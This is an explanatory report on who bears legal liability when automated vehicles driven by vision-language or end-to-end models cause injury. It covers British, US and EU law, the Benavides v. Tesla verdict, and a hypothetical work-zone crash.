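In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* requires the insurer to compensate people injured in an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if nobody controls it or needs to monitor it, so driver assistance doesn't count. Victims don't have to prove a defect or carelessness, so they can be paid before anyone establishes what went wrong. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident. But the Act doesn't define "caused", so an insurer could argue that a car that braked as hard as possible did not cause a collision with a child who ran into the road.

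The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the carmaker. The car's design matters at this stage, because the insurer has to prove the defect or carelessness. The Act also allows a policy to exclude injuries to an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay other victims, but it may recover that money from the person who skipped the update.

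Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who is in the vehicle and could take control but isn't controlling it. With some exceptions, this person commits no criminal offence through the way the vehicle drives. Instead, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*. Vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge also need a licensed operator.

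Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in operation. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on May 15, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that restrictions on marketing terms will follow on January 7, 2027. The government has consulted on ten draft safety principles, and CMS expects the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). Until the government authorises vehicles, the protection for users-in-charge has no practical effect.

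### What a claimant has to prove

Without a scheme like Britain's, an injured person usually sues for negligence, for a defective product, or for both.

To prove negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the injury. The claim concerns what people at the company did, such as releasing the car without testing it in work zones or keeping it on the road after learning of similar failures. Test reports and emails can prove this whether the model is a component or the core controller. If it is a component, the claimant can also look for documents showing how engineers decided how far the planner should rely on the model's output. Such documents usually exist.

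The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman have proposed a simpler test. A court would hold the manufacturer responsible if the "computer driver" failed to avoid a crash that a careful human driver would have avoided. The claimant would not have to examine the model. Most courts haven't adopted this test.

In a product claim, the claimant must show that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury. How careful the company was matters less. US product liability is mainly state law, which recognises three kinds of defect: a departure from the intended design, an unsafe design, and inadequate warnings. A model's mistake is usually a question of design, because every car in the fleet runs the same model, as intended.

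Many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Others ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and some use both tests. Courts in some states also let a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in ordinary use. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. An explosion is clearly a malfunction, and a sudden swerve into a barrier probably is too. It is much harder to say whether a car has malfunctioned when it passes a school at a legal speed.

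#### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known US verdict on driver assistance concerns an older system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

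*Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $42.6 million, which implies a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, and should have monitored their attention more closely. *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, published by Value the Markets, reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer also called the name "Autopilot" misleading. None of these arguments depends on how the driving software reached its decisions, and the crash happened about five years before Tesla introduced its end-to-end network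 for city streets. The case is therefore relevant to ODD limits, driver monitoring and marketing, but has little bearing on VLMs or VLAs.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total.

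ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

### One crash, two designs

Suppose road workers have closed one lane of a two-lane road, and a worker holds up a "STOP" sign so that oncoming traffic can use the open lane. A driverless car drives past the sign and injures another worker.

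In one version of the car, a supplier's VLM reads the sign as "SLOW" and indicates that the car may proceed, and the carmaker's planner acts on that output. In the other, a core model turns the camera images directly into a trajectory that passes the sign.

| | VLM and planner | Core model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the worker could sue | The operator, the carmaker and the VLM's supplier | The operator, the carmaker and the model's developer, if that is another company |
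| The defect | The VLM misreads such signs too often, or the planner trusts it too much | The car drives past a worker's stop sign |
| A safer alternative | A planner that waits until something else confirms the permission | A better-trained model, an independent run-time checker, or a route that avoids work zones |
| Records that could prove it | The image, the VLM's answer, the planner's response and the tests of both | The sensor recording, the exact model version, its work-zone tests and reports of earlier failures |

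#### The misread sign

The first car's log shows the answer "SLOW" next to an image of a "STOP" sign, so a jury can easily see the mistake. But one mistake doesn't prove the VLM was defective. If the supplier promised at most one error per 1,000 signs and the VLM meets that standard, the worker may have a better case against the carmaker, whose planner drove past a stop sign because of a single wrong answer.

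The alternative design is also easy to describe. An expert can change the planner's rule, replay the recorded scene and see whether the car stops. The carmaker could reply that a car with that rule would also wait when the sign really says "SLOW", blocking traffic at thousands of work zones. The court would have to weigh those delays against the injuries that the rule prevents.

The supplier and the carmaker would probably blame each other. In some states, the worker can collect full compensation from either company, but in Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share. If a jury there assigned 40% of the blame to a supplier that had gone bankrupt, the worker could lose 40% of the compensation.

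#### The unexplained trajectory

The second car's log contains no wrong answer about the sign, but the worker may not need one, because the alleged defect is the car's behaviour, which the video shows. If the model wrote a reason for its action, lawyers would quote it, although that reason may not have caused the trajectory.

Proving an alternative design is harder. "Train the model better" describes a goal, and the worker has to show that a better model was feasible. An expert could compare the model with another one in simulation. Suppose the expert creates 1,000 variations of the crash scene, and the car's model drives past the sign in 40 of them, while the alternative does so in 10. Even if the alternative's 10 failures are all among those 40 scenes, it stops in the other 30:

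*1 − 10/40 = 75%*

If the variations represent the crash well, there is at least a 75% chance that the alternative would have prevented it. US civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, and the calculation meets that standard without identifying which part of the model failed. But the expert needs access to the model and a realistic simulator, and the company may control both.

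US federal courts generally don't allow a claimant to use a later fix, such as the company's next version, to prove that the earlier product was defective. They may allow it as evidence that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this. An independent run-time checker may be a better alternative design for the worker to propose, because NVIDIA already describes one for its cars. The worker would still have to show that the checker would have recognised the sign or the closed lane.

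### How the EU directive changes the case

The EU's new product liability law makes both versions of the claim easier. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), officially Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction changed the date from December 9, so products first sold on December 9 are included.

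Cars already on the market stay under the old law, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market when the modification happens. A carmaker that replaced an old car's entire driving model could therefore bring the car under the new law if the change increased the risk in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee. Courts will have to decide which retrained models count as substantial modifications.

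#### Defects and defendants

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured worker doesn't have to present an alternative design, which would be the hardest part of the case against the core model. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

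A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could help claimants when thousands of cars run the same model, although it is unclear whether a software version counts as a production series.

Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud. The VLM's supplier is therefore a component manufacturer, and if a defect in the VLM made the car defective, the worker can claim full compensation from either the supplier or the carmaker. A voice assistant or a live traffic feed can also count as a component. The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the carmaker's design or instructions. It would probably argue that the planner should never have relied on a single reading of the sign.

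A carmaker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect came from software under its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies aren't penalized for improving their models.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. A company might argue that no available test would have revealed how its core model responds to a certain sign, but this defence would be much weaker if other companies had already published reports of similar failures.

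#### Evidence and presumptions

Once the worker has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the raw evidence is millions of lines of logs.

The worker still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product is defective in any of these situations:

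- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. This includes lacking a data recorder that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury in ordinary use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The last presumption suits the core model best. The preamble names machine learning as a source of complexity, and the worker doesn't have to explain how the model works. A similar presumption covers the link between the defect and the injury. The company can try to rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the worker with the sign had waved the car through.

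#### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were behind schedule. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws and twelve without a published draft. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company, so the country's older rules may still apply for a time.

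The national laws will also differ. Finland doesn't allow the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany largely does. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption based on technical difficulty, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

### Suppliers, licences and insurers

After the victim has been paid, contracts and national law determine how the companies divide the cost. A carmaker that buys a driving model needs a promise of compensation from the supplier. It also needs the supplier's test results, the exact model version and notice of changes, because it can't defend a claim without them.

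Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Reuters that Wayve's system was the "most advanced" but that it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions" (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). A carmaker that sold a vehicle with such a system in the EU would be liable for defects in the supplier's model as well as in its own brakes.

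The EU directive doesn't let companies limit an injured person's claim by contract, but they can agree among themselves who pays in the end. A carmaker may give up its right to recover money from a small software company, which makes it less risky for a start-up to supply a VLM, although the injured person could still sue the start-up.

#### Openly released models

Open licences usually leave the risk with whoever uses the software. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, offers no warranty and excludes most liability as far as the law allows. Some licences also restrict use. Meta's policy prohibits using its Llama models to operate transportation technology in ways that risk death or injury, so a carmaker would need to check whether it may put a driving model built on Llama in a car.

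The EU directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a carmaker builds such software into a car, the carmaker is liable for its defects. NVIDIA's position is less clear. It gives Alpamayo away but sells the processors that run it, and the directive can cover products that a company supplies free of charge as part of its business. The exemption also requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the software.

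Distillation also complicates liability, because the directive defines a component as something integrated into or connected with the product, and a teacher model never runs in the car. If a carmaker distils its own small model from Alpamayo 2 Super, an injured person may have no claim against NVIDIA as a component maker. If NVIDIA distils and supplies the small model, that model is a component. The same flaw in the teacher could therefore lead to claims against different companies, depending on who distilled the model.

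#### Approving the driving system separately

Britain's October 2026 paper on approving an ADS as a "separate technical unit" lists unclear legal responsibility as one of the challenges. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the paper compares an ADS with lighting, tyres, glazing and fuel systems, for which separate approvals already divide responsibility between suppliers and vehicle manufacturers.

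An ADS is harder to assess separately from the car than a tyre is. Engineers can measure most of a tyre's important properties without the car, but how an ADS drives depends on the car's cameras, brakes and weight. After the work-zone crash, the supplier could say its approved system failed because the carmaker had mounted a camera badly, and the carmaker could say it had relied on the approval. The paper suggests shared requirements for safety management and validation in the vehicle, which would at least produce evidence about how the parts work together.

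Approval wouldn't protect either company from an EU product claim. Following the law is a defence only if compliance itself caused the defect.

#### Insurers

Insurers often pay victims before establishing the cause of an accident. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special reports that Sompo Japan plans to do this quickly after automated driving accidents, then investigate and recover the money from whoever is responsible, such as the manufacturer. Sompo Japan automatically adds cover to voluntary policies to help victims when the cause is unknown or someone has hacked the car. Japan intends to keep its existing law, which makes whoever operates a vehicle for their own benefit responsible for injuries.

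Insurers need crash data to recover money from manufacturers. Thatcham Research, a British motor research centre, has stressed that it is important for insurers to have access to data after a collision, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham Research supports automated vehicles consultation*. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* reports that the British government is considering wider access, while manufacturers want limits on what they must share.

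Insurers sometimes oppose stronger claims against manufacturers. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief supporting Tesla, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. Broad product liability would help motor insurers recover money from carmakers, but many insurers also cover businesses against liability claims.

### Does opacity protect the manufacturer?

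Critics of core controllers worry that manufacturers will escape liability because nobody can find the fault in billions of parameters. The usual reply is that strict liability and legal presumptions remove the need to find it. The strength of this reply depends on the country and the size of the claim.

For a serious injury covered by the EU directive, the reply is mostly right. Opacity makes it easier for the worker to show that proof is excessively difficult, and a manufacturer that can't explain its model will struggle to rebut the presumption of a defect. But the worker must still show that a defect is likely. This is fairly easy if the car ran a stop sign, but much harder if it was driving at a legal speed and hit a child who stepped out from behind a van, because a car without a defect might have hit the child too.

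In Britain, the victim is paid even if the model is opaque, but the insurer may then be unable to recover the money. Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and lacks the new EU presumptions. If insurers can't prove defects, they will bear the cost and probably pass it on through premiums. They have an advantage over individual claimants because they see many crashes involving the same model and may notice a pattern. In the EU, an insurer that takes over a victim's rights can make the product claim itself.

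An opaque model protects manufacturers most in US states that require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, especially against small claims. Suppose a crash causes $20,000 of damage and the owner has a 75% chance of winning. The claim is worth $15,000 on average, so the owner has no reason to pay an expert $100,000 to test the model in simulation. A log showing that the system misread a sign might let the owner prove the case for much less. Families of people killed in crashes can usually find lawyers willing to fund the experts, because the possible award is far larger.

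Missing records can protect a manufacturer whichever design it uses. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find important data from the Benavides crash, and that an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. A more readable model wouldn't have solved that problem. The EU's presumptions for undisclosed evidence and missing data recorders address it directly and reduce manufacturers' incentive to record less data.

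In supervised cars, the driver's share of the blame may limit the manufacturer's liability more than the model's opacity does. The Benavides jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Under the EU directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would have to compensate an injured bystander in full even if the driver was also at fault, and then try to recover the driver's share.
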